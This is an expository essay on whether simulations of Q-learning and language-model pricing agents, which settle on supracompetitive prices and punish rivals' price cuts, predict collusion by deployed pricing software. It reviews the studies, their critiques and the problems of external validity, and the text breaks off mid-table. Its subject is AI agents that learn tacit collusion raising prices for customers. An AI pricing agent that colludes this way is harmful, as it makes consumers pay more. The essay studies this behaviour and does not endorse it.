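# How much simulated multi-agent experiments should shape forecasts about deployed AI

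## Simulated agents, tacit collusion and external validity

A multi-agent simulation is an experiment in which several AI agents interact in a sandbox, an artificial environment such as a market, town or office where their actions do not affect the outside world. Researchers have reported collusion, conflict and cooperation among agents in sandboxes. People disagree about how much these reports should change expectations about deployed AI systems, and their arguments draw on ideas from economics and the theory of experiments.

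Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran one of the best-known simulations of tacit collusion. Two programs sell competing products. In each period, both post prices simultaneously, a formula calculates how much each one sells, and each then sees the other's price. The programs start with no knowledge of demand, have no instruction to cooperate, and cannot communicate. They settled on prices well above the competitive level. Suppose that two online retailers plan to hand their pricing to learning software next spring, and that a forecaster who hasn't read about the simulation puts the probability of their customers paying more as a result at 5%. After reading about it, should the forecaster raise that probability to 6%, or to 50%?

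### The pricing game

The artificial market is a repeated pricing game. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later put language models into the same market, apart from some rescaling of units, so one set of numbers serves for both lines of work. Customers buy from seller 1, buy from seller 2, or buy nothing. The logit demand formula, which economists also use for real industries, gives seller 1 this share of them:

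q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and 2 is the quality of each product. The 0.25 measures how different customers think the products are; as it shrinks towards zero, the cheaper seller makes all the sales. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of not buying. Each unit costs 1 to make, so seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

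*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives two benchmark prices. At the Nash price, 1.4729, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone in a single round, and each earns 0.2229. This is the competitive benchmark, although it is well above cost because the products differ and a seller that charges slightly more than its rival still keeps some customers. At the monopoly price, 1.9250, the sellers' joint profit is highest and each earns 0.3375, about 51% more than at the Nash price. Any price above 1.4729 is supracompetitive, regardless of its cause.

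The demand formula also gives the profits when the sellers part ways:

| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4729 | 1.4729 | 0.2229 | 0.2229 |
| 1.9250 | 1.9250 | 0.3375 | 0.3375 |
| 1.6617 | 1.9250 | 0.4117 | 0.2008 |
| 1.4729 | 1.9250 | 0.3679 | 0.1180 |

The third row shows why the sellers would find it hard to sustain the monopoly price. When one charges it, the other's most profitable reply is to undercut to 1.6617. In a one-round game, each seller would be tempted to undercut, and the temptation would disappear only at 1.4729.

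Researchers usually report how far profits rose by means of the profit gain, Δ:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

Suppose both sellers charge 1.70. Each then earns 0.3042, and Δ = (0.3042 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229) = 0.71. That price is only halfway between Nash and monopoly, but it earns 71% of the possible extra profit because the profit curve flattens near the top. A reader who takes Δ for the size of the price rise will overestimate it. Δ is also slightly distorted at the bottom of the scale, because Calvano and colleagues' programs chose among fifteen prices, none of them exactly the Nash price of 1.4729. Two sellers at the nearest price above it already have a Δ of about 0.12.

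### Tacit collusion

When the game repeats, a seller's price tomorrow can depend on what its rival charges today. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, describe the simplest arrangement of this sort. Everyone keeps to the high price as long as everyone else has done so, and after any cut all sellers go back to the competitive price for good. In the baseline market a seller who keeps to the monopoly price earns 0.3375 in every period. One who undercuts earns 0.4117 once and 0.2229 ever after. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's. Keeping to the high price pays if

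0.3375 / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.4117 + δ × 0.2229 / (1 − δ)

which comes to δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40% and set δ to 0.95 in their baseline, so patience is not what would stop these sellers. That high prices can hold does not mean that they will. As Ivaldi and colleagues point out, theory identifies the possible equilibria of an industry but so far does not predict which of them will emerge.

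Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion by the link between a firm's current price and its rivals' later prices. Firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing. The collusion is tacit when they do this without communicating. US antitrust law forbids the agreement, not the high price, so on Harrington's reading two programs that collude by themselves break no law.

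A high price alone therefore does not show collusion. In Harrington's example, a government imposes a price floor above the competitive level, which keeps prices high without any reward or punishment. Learning programs can also raise prices by mistake. Calvano and colleagues discuss earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which sellers held back output, and so raised prices, even when they kept no record of past moves and gave future profit no weight. Such sellers cannot punish anyone, so they had most likely failed to find the more profitable move.

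The cause of high prices matters for a forecast. Software that overprices by mistake loses profit, so its owner has a reason to replace it. If a rival would punish any price cut, the owner has no such reason, and better software might keep the price where it is. The term "algorithmic collusion" covers both cases. Fish and colleagues use it for supracompetitive outcomes that learning programs produce without being designed to, as do Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*. Researchers can therefore report collusion from prices alone.

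### How a Q-learning seller learns

The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market run Q-learning, a trial-and-error method built around a table. Each row of the table is a state, here the pair of prices from the last period. Each column is a price that the program could charge now. The cell where they meet holds an estimate, Q, of the discounted profit from charging that price in that state and choosing well afterwards. After every period the program revises one cell, the one it has just used:

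new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × max Q(s′))

Here s is the state, a is the price charged, π is the profit just earned, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′) is the largest entry in the row for s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old estimate is replaced by new information. As before, δ is the discount factor.

Allowing only two prices, 1.4729 and 1.9250, simplifies the arithmetic, and den Boer and colleagues do the same. The table then has four rows and two columns. Calvano and colleagues set its initial values as if the rival chose its prices at random. For the low price, that means averaging 0.2229 and 0.3679 and dividing by 1 − 0.95, which gives 5.908. The same calculation gives 4.555 for the high price.

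Now let both sellers charge 1.9250 in one period and, by chance, again in the next. The seller earns 0.3375 and the state stays the same, so the largest entry in the next row is still 5.908. With α = 0.15 the cell for the high price becomes

0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908) = 4.764

The other seven cells do not change. The low price still has the better estimate, 5.908 against 4.764. If that estimate stayed fixed, the high price would need 22 such updates to overtake it.

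Those early updates have to come from random choices. With probability ε, the exploration rate, the program picks a price at random; otherwise it picks the price with the highest estimate in its table. The exploration rate falls over time as ε = exp(−βt), where t counts periods. With β at 0.000004, a value that Calvano and colleagues use for much of their analysis, a seller acts at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million. The simulations run for hundreds of thousands of periods or more because the full version, with fifteen prices, has 225 states and 3,375 cells, and the rival's behaviour keeps changing.

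### Sellers built from language models

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts repeatedly in an environment through text and tools. It starts out trained on large amounts of text, rather than with a table to fill, and it receives its situation as text. In the experiments of Fish and colleagues, each run lasts 300 periods, and each period begins with a written prompt. The prompt contains an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the unit cost, and a ceiling above which pricing makes no sense. It also includes prices and the seller's own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, and the plans and insights the model wrote down in the previous period. The model returns an explanation, new notes and a price.

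The long training period was one of the main reasons to doubt that any firm would use a Q-learning seller, and a language model can set prices without it. Fish and colleagues cite several airlines, including Delta, that have recently adopted generative-AI pricing tools. However, a language model's strategy is harder for researchers to inspect. They can read from a Q-table exactly what the program would do in any state, including states that never came up. With a language model, they have to create the situation and observe the response, and the wording of the prompt might also affect the result.

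### Four gaps between sandbox and use

*External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) defines external validity as the extent to which inferences from a study's sample apply to a broader population or to other target populations. The paper uses "transportability" only for inferences to a population the sample did not come from. Applying a sandbox result to deployed software is a transportability problem, because the simulated market was not drawn from real ones. More runs of the same simulation will narrow the error bars but will not make the result more transportable.

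*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023), a political science paper, divides external validity into four dimensions: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. A slightly different division is more useful for interacting agents, because much of what each agent faces is other agents. An effect found in a sandbox transfers if it persists when the agent, its rivals and the environment are replaced by those in real use. A forecaster must also check that the experiment measured the effect being forecast.

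Simulations often test the wrong kind of agent. Most of the simulation literature uses Q-learning, but Bichler and colleagues find little evidence that Q-learning is particularly important or widespread in actual pricing. The learning programs that sellers do use are often much simpler than the deep learning behind modern AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). Forecasters therefore need an argument for applying results about one kind of program to another.

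In the baseline simulation, both sellers also run the same program with the same settings and the same starting table. A real retailer may face a competitor that uses different software, a fixed rule such as "one cent below the cheapest offer", or a manager who checks prices once a week. A strategy that keeps prices high against a copy of itself may not do so against these competitors.

The baseline market has two sellers, constant costs, steady demand, fully visible prices and no new entrants. Bichler and colleagues argue that if collusion does not arise in such a simple game, it may be even less likely in a complex one, and that if it does arise, this strongly indicates that it may also occur in more complex settings. The second inference looks too strong, because the baseline favours collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues list few competitors, barriers to entry and transparent prices among the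 conditions that make collusion easier, and the baseline has all three.

The last gap is that the experiments measure a different outcome from the one a forecaster needs. Calvano and colleagues compute Δ after the programs have stopped changing, and Fish and colleagues average over the last 50 periods of a run. The forecaster wants to know what customers pay from the day of adoption, including any time when the software is still experimenting. In real markets, outside observers can rarely compute Δ, because the Nash and monopoly prices depend on costs and demand that they seldom know.

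### That, why and how often

A simulation can support three kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence. The weakest is an existence result, a finding that an outcome can occur under stated conditions, with no claim about how often it occurs elsewhere. One well-documented run is enough to support it. Calvano and colleagues call their own work a proof of concept. *How-possibly explanations in economics* (2021) contrasts a related notion from philosophy of science, the how-possibly explanation, with the how-actually explanation, which has to give the real cause of a real event. Existence results are still useful. The simulations have made it hard to maintain that programs would never reach high prices without communicating with each other.

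Explaining why prices stay high takes more evidence, usually from an intervention. To test for punishment, researchers force one seller to cut its price and watch how the other responds. But den Boer and colleagues show that this test can mislead, since strategies that are not collusive can produce the same price pattern after a forced cut. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) finds a similar difficulty when language models stand in for people in social dilemmas on networks, where similar group outcomes did not guarantee similar decision mechanisms. Identifying the mechanism is worth the effort because it indicates which of the four gaps is dangerous. An unfamiliar rival is the main concern if punishment keeps the price high, whereas a better program is the main concern if the price is high because the sellers learned poorly.

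Forecasters most want to know how often something happens, and simulations are least useful for estimating that. Suppose 900 of 1,000 simulated sessions end above the Nash price. That 90% is a frequency across random draws under settings the researchers picked, and it could change with a different learning rate or a third seller. Estimating how often this happens in online retail would require data that no simulation contains, such as how many markets have only a few sellers and how many of those sellers let learning software set the price.

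## Q-learning pricing simulations and whether they show collusion

Much of the case that pricing software can learn on its own to collude rests on one simulation by Calvano and colleagues, in which two Q-learning sellers competed with each other. Economists agree that the sellers ended up charging high prices but disagree about why, and the forecast for deployed pricing software depends on the reason.

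### The baseline result

The sellers choose among fifteen evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 (just below the Nash price) to 1.97 (just above the monopoly price), and they remember only the last period. Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of the learning rate α and 100 values of β, which sets how fast random exploration fades, and ran 1,000 sessions for each of the 10,000 combinations. A session ended once both sellers' preferred prices in all 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Nearly every session did so after between 400,000 and several million periods.

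Average Δ was between 70% and 90% across the full range of settings. Prices were almost always above the Nash price and rarely as high as the monopoly price. Most of the closer analysis uses one combination, α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004, where Δ averaged 85%. In 64% of those sessions both sellers ended on constant prices, in 24% they ended in a two-period cycle, and in 12% the cycle was longer. Only 28% of sessions ended with both sellers charging the same price period after period, even though the two programs were identical at the start.

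Calvano and colleagues also ran the sellers under conditions in which punishment cannot work. Sellers with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid would produce by itself. When the researchers lowered δ, the weight on future profit, Δ fell steadily and reached 16% at δ = 0.35, not far above the 12% the grid alone can produce. Below 0.35, Δ rose a little again, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues think a low δ also disturbs the learning itself. So these sellers price more or less competitively when they have no way to deter a price cut.

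Waltman and Kaymak's quantity-setting sellers failed this check for collusion. Calvano and colleagues point out that these sellers held back even more output when they had neither memory nor any interest in future profit.

### The forced price cut

To look for punishment directly, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of sellers that had finished learning and forced one to charge, for a single period, the price that earned it the most against its rival's current price. The rival kept using its learned strategy throughout, and the other seller returned to its own learned strategy in the next period.

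After a forced price cut, the rival on average cut its own price immediately. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Among sessions in which both sellers charged the same constant price, the most common price was 1.78. In the sessions at that price, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut, and the seller forced to cut lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit. More than 95% of forced cuts lost money.

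Two details support reading this as punishment. After a small forced price cut, both sellers went even lower in the next period, which is hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point. Also, the combinations of α and β that produced the harshest retaliation tended to produce the highest profits (a correlation of 0.76). The retaliation never became a permanent price war, plausibly because, as Calvano and colleagues argue, with so much random experimentation one seller would soon stray by accident and trap both in one. In 92% of sessions, the sellers returned to their usual prices from all 225 states.

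### Variations on the market

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market, one feature at a time.

| Market | Δ |
|---|---|
| Baseline, two sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost cut from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Random swings in demand, larger version | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Identical products | above 77% |
| 100 possible prices instead of fifteen | 70% |
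| Price range extended down to just below cost | above 60% |

None of these changes brings Δ near zero. The row on entry and exit deserves the most attention, because sellers constantly enter and leave real online markets. In that version, both sellers were playing best replies to each other in under 10% of sessions, the punishments were mild, and many price cuts would have been profitable. Profits still stayed well above the competitive level, so something other than punishment must be contributing to them.

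Calvano and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, but they also write that the findings "should probably ring an alarm bell" for competition policy. They note that they did not combine the changes in the table. They also did not test lasting shocks to one seller's costs or demand, which would leave its rival unable to tell whether a price cut was a response to the shock or cheating. They also list learning speed and rivals that run different programs as open problems.

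*Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018) tested Q-learning in a market where two sellers of an identical product take turns setting prices. Each seller reacts only to its rival's current price. The cheaper seller gets every customer, and if both charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.125 per period. When the sellers had few prices to choose from, they often settled on a high one and punished price cuts. With a finer price grid, they increasingly fell into cycles, in which a long run of small undercuts was followed by a jump back up. The cycles kept average prices above Klein's competitive benchmark, but they were generally not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one seller could have earned more with a different strategy. Real shops price in cents, so the finer grid is more relevant. Calvano and colleagues' sellers coped better with a fine grid, as the row for 100 prices shows,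 and it isn't clear which of the two markets is closer to online retail.

### Fifteen prices reduced to two

With fifteen prices, the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits. Den Boer and colleagues limit the market to two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price, which leaves 16 strategies per seller and 256 pairs, few enough to check every one.

The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, because in a single round each seller does better with the low price whatever its rival does, yet both earn more if both charge the high one. In the repeated game, den Boer and colleagues found at most three equilibria, and in all of them both sellers use the same strategy. Both may charge the low price forever ("always defect"). Both may play grim trigger, charging the high price only if both did so in the previous period. Or both may play win-stay-lose-shift, charging the high price if the two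 prices matched in the previous period and the low price otherwise.

Win-stay-lose-shift punishes a price cut for one period. The seller that cuts earns 0.3679 instead of 0.3375, a gain of 0.0304. In the next period both sellers charge the low price and it earns 0.2229, a loss of 0.1146. Both then return to the high price. Cutting therefore loses money whenever the discount factor δ exceeds 0.0304/0.1146, or about 0.27. At δ = 0.95, the discounted loss is more than three times the gain.

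Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions with α = 0.15, δ = 0.95 and a faster fade of exploration than in the original, since two prices need less of it. The sessions ended like this:

| Final strategies | When a seller charges the high price | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Both win-stay-lose-shift | After the two prices matched | about 41% |
| Both always defect | Never | 3.6% |
| Both grim trigger | After both charged the high price | 2.4% |
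| Not an equilibrium | Varies | about 53% |

Both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time. The two collusive equilibria can account for at most 43 of those 75 percentage points. Den Boer and colleagues therefore reject the claim that Q-learning sellers "systematically" learn to collude.

I would be wrong to read the 53% as sessions without punishment, however, and the reason lies in the definition of equilibrium.

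Den Boer and colleagues require each seller's strategy to be the best reply in all four states, including states the sellers never reach. Two tit-for-tat sellers, each copying the other's last price, punish every price cut but fail this requirement. Calvano and colleagues report that about half of sessions end in equilibrium, but they require best replies only along the path the sellers follow. They also report that their sellers very rarely meet the stricter standard.

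In the small market, algorithms can learn to collude only once they price at random less often. While a rival picks its price at random more than about 52% of the time, always defecting is the only equilibrium. Grim trigger becomes a possible equilibrium below that level, and win-stay-lose-shift below 29%. With den Boer and colleagues' settings, random pricing falls to those levels after 6,633 and 12,308 periods, and the two strategies began to spread in the simulations at about those times. This wait is one reason convergence is slow.

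### A price pattern that can mislead

Den Boer and colleagues' best-known objection is that a dip and recovery in prices after a forced cut do not prove that the high price is an equilibrium. Suppose two sellers both charge the low price in the period after seller 1 undercuts, and the high price at all other times. If a researcher forces seller 1 to cut its price, seller 2 appears to retaliate, both prices recover a period later, and seller 1 loses money. This is the pattern Calvano and colleagues found. But seller 2 could undercut in every period without any response, and earn 0.3679 instead of 0.3375. It charges the high price only because it has not learned this.

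They similarly object that a high Δ, the measure of profit gain, doesn't establish collusion. Two sellers who always charge the monopoly price, regardless of what the other does, have a Δ of 1 even though neither punishes the other for cutting its price.

Both objections are right, but the original paper contains better evidence than either the dip or Δ. Calvano and colleagues calculated each seller's best reply to its rival's final strategy and measured how much profit the seller lost by not playing it. The average loss in their main experiment was 0.2%, whereas Seller 2 in the example above loses about 8%. In the full market, the demand formula implies that a seller charging 1.78 whose rival never reacted could earn about 10% more by cutting its price to roughly 1.61 and keeping it there. The average loss could not be as low as 0.2% if many sellers were missing an opportunity like that,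 so in most sessions the rival's reaction must be what makes a lower price unattractive.

Den Boer and colleagues reply that a small loss shows only that the sellers are near some equilibrium, which need not be collusive. That would be a good answer if prices were close to the Nash level, but at prices far above it, a seller can be near its best reply only if its rival would respond to a price cut. They do not claim that the fifteen-price results are mostly free of collusion, only that the published argument fails to establish collusion.

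### Profit that comes from the price grid

Most of the fifteen prices are above the competitive level. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that if both sellers pick from this list at random, the average price is 1.699 and each seller earns 0.2799. That gives a Δ of about 0.50, even though the programs have learned nothing. If the fifteen prices are instead centred on the Nash price, with the lowest just above cost, random sellers each earn 0.1723, which is below the Nash profit and gives a Δ of about −0.44.

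The choice of the list of allowed prices matters a great deal to an owner who discounts future profit at δ = 0.95. Such an owner gets all but 0.1% of the total value from the first 165 periods, and the programs choose at random in more than 164 of those on average, so any gain comes from the list. Den Boer and colleagues see no obvious reason for two firms to pick a list weighted toward high prices unless they already know the demand or intend to price high.

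This objection does not explain the final prices, because the sellers have stopped choosing at random by then. When Calvano and colleagues extended the list of prices to just below cost, the final Δ fell but stayed above 60%.

In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues found that the share of sessions ending in a collusive equilibrium dropped towards zero as the discount factor δ approached 1, although standard theory says that more patient sellers find it easier to collude. This may be because the correct table entries become so large that the learned values never reach them. On the original fifteen-price list, Δ remained between 70% and 90%. A firm that changes its prices daily and faces an annual interest rate of 3.7% has a δ of about 0.9999, so at realistic levels of patience a high Δ may be very weak evidence of punishment.

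### High prices from poor learning

Several groups of economists think that flaws in the learning process are enough to produce high prices. In the simplest account, the flaw is that a seller updates its profit estimate for a price only when it charges that price. Consider two sellers with no memory of past prices and no interest in future profits. Both happened to try the low price at the same time, so each estimates that it earns 0.2229. They now both charge the high price and earn 0.3375. Either could earn 0.3679 by undercutting the other, but its estimate for the low price will stay at 0.2229 until it charges that price again.

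Economists call this asynchronous updating, because the program revises only the entry for the price it has just charged. A synchronous program also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and revises those entries too. In the example, it would raise the low-price entry towards 0.3679 and soon undercut. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes simulated both kinds. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) reports that the asynchronous sellers could sustain prices close to the monopoly level, while the synchronous ones priced competitively. Full synchronous updating requires knowledge of demand that a retailer may not have. But *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) notes that, in the same simulations, giving the programs only the information that demand falls as price rises reduced the effect substantially.

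Abada and Lambin simulated sellers trading stored goods in a market modelled on energy, and they attribute the seemingly collusive results to programs that explored too little to find better strategies. It is doubtful that this also explains the results for sellers with memory. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, only 1% of sessions ended in a collusive equilibrium when exploration faded very fast, compared with about 55% when it faded very slowly. The extra early exploration helped those sellers find punishment strategies. However, exploration at a constant rate of 10% that never faded led to much less collusion.

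Epivent and Lambin repeated the forced-deviation test with a price rise instead of a cut, and the rival punished that too. Punishing a price rise can be part of a collusive equilibrium, even though the rise hands customers to the rival. Chica and colleagues prove this for grim trigger, which they define as a return to the competitive price after any departure from the agreed one, upward or downward. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025) therefore go too far in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* when they call the pattern inconsistent with any rational collusive strategy. The finding suggests that the sellers have learned to keep to one familiar pair of prices and to react badly to anything else. In a real market, a retailer may raise its price because a supplier did, and such a reaction could then set off a price war even though no seller cheated.

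### Two causes in one simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a financial market and found punishment under some conditions and poor learning under others. Their Q-learning speculators know what an asset is worth and trade alongside investors who place random orders ("noise traders"), investors who respond only to the price, and a market maker who sets the price. A speculator who trades aggressively pushes the price towards the true value and lowers profits for all the speculators, so trading less aggressively is like a retailer keeping its price high.

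When there was little random trading and the price followed the asset's value only loosely, the programs acting as speculators learned a price-trigger strategy. If the price moved far from the level they expected when all of them traded with restraint, they all traded aggressively for a time. Dou and colleagues prove that no such strategy can be an equilibrium when there is a lot of random trading or the price follows the value closely, but the programs still earned more than competitive profits under those conditions.

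The simulated speculators all end up trading cautiously because bad luck and good luck affect a Q-table differently. Aggressive orders have volatile results. After a few bad results, the program stops placing them, so the low estimate in its table is never corrected. After a few good results, it keeps placing them, so later results average out the good luck, and a bad run may still come. Over time, the program discards aggressive orders more often than it should.

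The two causes respond differently to changes in the market, which gives researchers a way to tell them apart:

| Change | Profits held up by price triggers | Profits held up by learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Less random trading | Rise | Fall |
| More patient speculators | Rise | Hardly change |

As in the price-trigger column, the profits of Calvano and colleagues' sellers fell sharply when the sellers became less patient. But not all of the trading results carry over to retail. Pai and colleagues describe a later simulation by Calvano's group in which random demand shocks hid the rival's behaviour. With enough time to learn, those sellers kept prices high through temporary price wars, some of which began after an unfavourable demand shock rather than a rival's price cut.

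### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano's group has replied to the critics twice. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) answered Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*. They argued that the result depends on whether programs explore at random or mechanically, and that asynchronous sellers that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. Their 2020 paper has an example of mechanical exploration. If every table entry starts far too high, the entry for a price falls when the seller tries it, so the seller moves on to another price. Sellers that explored only in this way reached almost perfect collusion as measured by Δ, a result that now looks less impressive.

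In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) concede to critics that learning programs sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible by design or could not be an equilibrium. They call such cases spurious and look to the rate and mode of exploration to explain when these cases arise.

Chica and colleagues have since proved how spurious collusion can last. In their model, sellers explore until a deadline and then always charge the price with the highest entry in their Q-tables. The high price becomes permanent if, for every seller at the deadline, it has the highest entry in the states that matter and no other price has an entry above the value of charging the high price forever.

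In the two-price market with δ = 0.95, charging the high price forever is worth 0.3375/0.05 = 6.75. The low price's entry starts below that, at 5.908. Suppose a run of joint high prices lifts the high-price entry above 5.908 in both sellers' tables, and exploration then ends. Both sellers then keep charging the high price, and its entry climbs towards 6.75. Undercutting a rival that never reacts would be worth more, 0.3679/0.05 or about 7.36, but neither seller learns this because neither charges the low price again.

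Chica and colleagues also show that sellers starting from a table of zeros have a probability above zero of reaching this point. The minimum probability they guarantee is at most 1 in 50,625 for two sellers and fifteen prices, so the proof establishes that this can happen but not how often. The same argument works for the competitive price, so chance during exploration can decide where the sellers end up.

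Several strategies may produce a permanently high price. Sellers may charge it regardless of what their rivals do, which Chica and colleagues call naive collusion. This is not an equilibrium unless the high price is already a Nash price. Sellers may also play grim trigger, or drop to the competitive price after a deviation and then raise prices again in steps. A regulator who tests for punishment would miss naive collusion.

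### What the cause means for transfer

Calvano and colleagues make the stronger case about what most of the trained sellers are doing in the baseline simulation. These sellers have memory and give up very little profit, which would be impossible at such high prices unless rivals responded to price cuts. The critics have shown that neither Δ nor a dip and recovery can establish this in other simulations, and that sellers who cannot punish may still charge high prices. They have also shown that an owner's early profits in this market come from the list of prices. The claim of systematic collusion fails the two-price test, in which fewer than half of the sessions reached a collusive equilibrium.

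A forecaster would need to check for each cause separately in the case of the two retailers who plan to hand over their pricing to software next spring. If the software can choose from more prices above today's level than below it, prices would rise from the first day, before the software had learned anything. The forecaster could check for this by asking what minimum and maximum prices the retailers intend to set. If the allowed prices are spread evenly around today's, this part of the simulated effect should largely disappear.

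Stale estimates should matter most for software that learns only from its own sales and rarely tries a lower price, and much less for software that estimates a demand curve, because it can use each sale to estimate demand at prices the retailer did not charge. The owner can also gain a lot by fixing the problem. In the two-price market, a seller whose rival never reacts gains 9% by undercutting.

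Owners may not fix the flaws in their pricing programs. Conjeaud studied owners who choose how much their memoryless Q-learning programs explore. Each owner has an incentive to make its program explore more than its rival's, so as to exploit it. This lowers joint profits, but both owners still earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium. They could adjust only this one setting, however, and could not buy a different kind of program. Dou and colleagues suggest that speculators would avoid better algorithms altogether, because an arms race would leave all of them with minimal profits. That seems unlikely without some way to punish the first speculator to upgrade, who would profit until the others caught up.

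If sellers keep prices high by punishing price cuts, a retailer who tests a lower price will see profits fall, by 3% to 4% in the simulated example, and may well conclude that the software was right. But prices stay high only if the rival has learned to respond to a cut by lowering its own price and then to return to the high price. The simulated sellers learned this over hundreds of thousands of periods with one particular partner. A forecast for the retailers therefore depends heavily on whether both will run similar programs against each other for long enough, in a market where costs and competitors don't change.

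## Tests with faster learning, larger state spaces and unlike rivals

The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' simulations needed between 400,000 and several million periods to settle on their strategies. A period lasts from one price change to the next, so how long this would take in calendar time depends on how often a shop reprices.

| Periods | Daily repricing | Hourly repricing | Repricing every minute |
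|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 55 years | 2.3 years | 14 days |
| 50,000 | 137 years | 5.7 years | 35 days |
| 400,000 | 1,100 years | 46 years | 278 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 114 years | 1.9 years |

A period has to be long enough for customers to respond to the new price, as Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. A shop with ten sales a day learns almost nothing from a price it charges for one minute, so the last column may be less practical than it looks.

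Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning*, converted periods into calendar time for Amazon, which accepted at most 30 price updates an hour. At that rate, the 850,000 periods that Q-learning sellers took on average would last more than three years. Hettich also cites evidence that the average product stayed on Amazon for 15 to 30 days and that most price changes came more than half an hour apart. A product on sale for 30 days, with a new price every half hour, would have 1,440 periods.

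### Profits that arrive too late

Firms also discount profits that arrive late. Den Boer and colleagues define the effective time horizon as the number of periods after which all remaining profits together add less than 0.1% to the total. In the baseline market, the lowest profit that a single period can bring is 0.0911 and the highest is 0.4270. Profits after period T are therefore worth at most 0.4270 × δ^(T+1) / (1 − δ), and the whole stream is worth at least 0.0911 × δ / (1 − δ). Dividing one by the other leaves (0.4270 / 0.0911) × δ^T, which falls below 0.001 once

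T ≥ log(0.0911 / (1000 × 0.4270)) / log(δ)

For δ = 0.95 this is 8.45 / 0.0513, or 164.8, so the horizon is 165 periods. The sellers start to collude thousands of horizons later.

The calculation is correct, but 0.95 is a strange discount factor for software that reprices often. A firm using it hourly would value a dollar of profit next week at about 0.02 cents. With an annual interest rate of 3.7%, the same formula gives a horizon of about 230 years, however long a period lasts. At that rate, a shop that reprices hourly and waits 46 years still has about 19% of the value of its profit stream to come. A shop that reprices every minute and waits the same number of periods, or 278 days, has 97% to come, while one that reprices daily and waits that many periods has practically nothing.

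In the published version of their paper, den Boer and colleagues conclude that when Q-learning does find a collusive equilibrium, it finds it too late to matter for the firm's objective. That holds at δ = 0.95, and for daily repricing at any ordinary interest rate. For faster repricing, the bigger obstacle is that costs, products and competitors would have to stay the same while the algorithm learns. Setting δ closer to 1 in the program does not help much either, because the two-price sellers in the paper then reached collusive equilibria less often.

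### Why the sellers cannot collude early

While a rival picks all its prices at random, a price cut has no effect on what the rival charges next, so a seller cannot deter it. The seller's best price is therefore the same in every state, about 1.58 in the baseline market. Den Boer and colleagues prove that both sellers charging this price is the only equilibrium as long as the exploration rate ε stays above some threshold.

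In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, win-stay-lose-shift became an equilibrium only after about 12,300 periods, when exploration had fallen to 29%. With the original simulation's β, exploration fades 25 times more slowly, so it would take about 308,000 periods to fall that far. The researchers could not compute the threshold for fifteen prices by brute force, but if it is similar, reaching it would take up most of the 400,000 periods that the quickest sessions took.

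Even then, the sellers need luck, because they learn that joint high prices are profitable only if both happen to charge the high price at the same time. In the two-price market, the probability of this is about 2% per period when the equilibrium first appears, and less than 0.01% by period 40,000. Both sellers must also learn this at nearly the same time. A seller that raises its price alone earns 0.1180 while its rival undercuts it, and its estimate for the high price falls again.

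Den Boer and colleagues tried to avoid the wait by starting the exploration rate at 29%. Learning was still slow, and about 36% of sessions ended in win-stay-lose-shift, down from 41%.

### Tables that grow too fast

The size of the Q-table also slows learning. With m possible prices, n sellers and k periods of memory, the table has m^(nk) rows and m columns, so m^(nk+1) cells. Frick uses 20 visits per cell to illustrate how much experience a table needs. At that rate, the table needs 20m^(nk+1) visits in total, a number that grows exponentially with the number of sellers.

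| Market | Cells | Periods for 20 visits per cell | At hourly repricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, 15 prices, one period of memory | 3,375 | 67,500 | 8 years |
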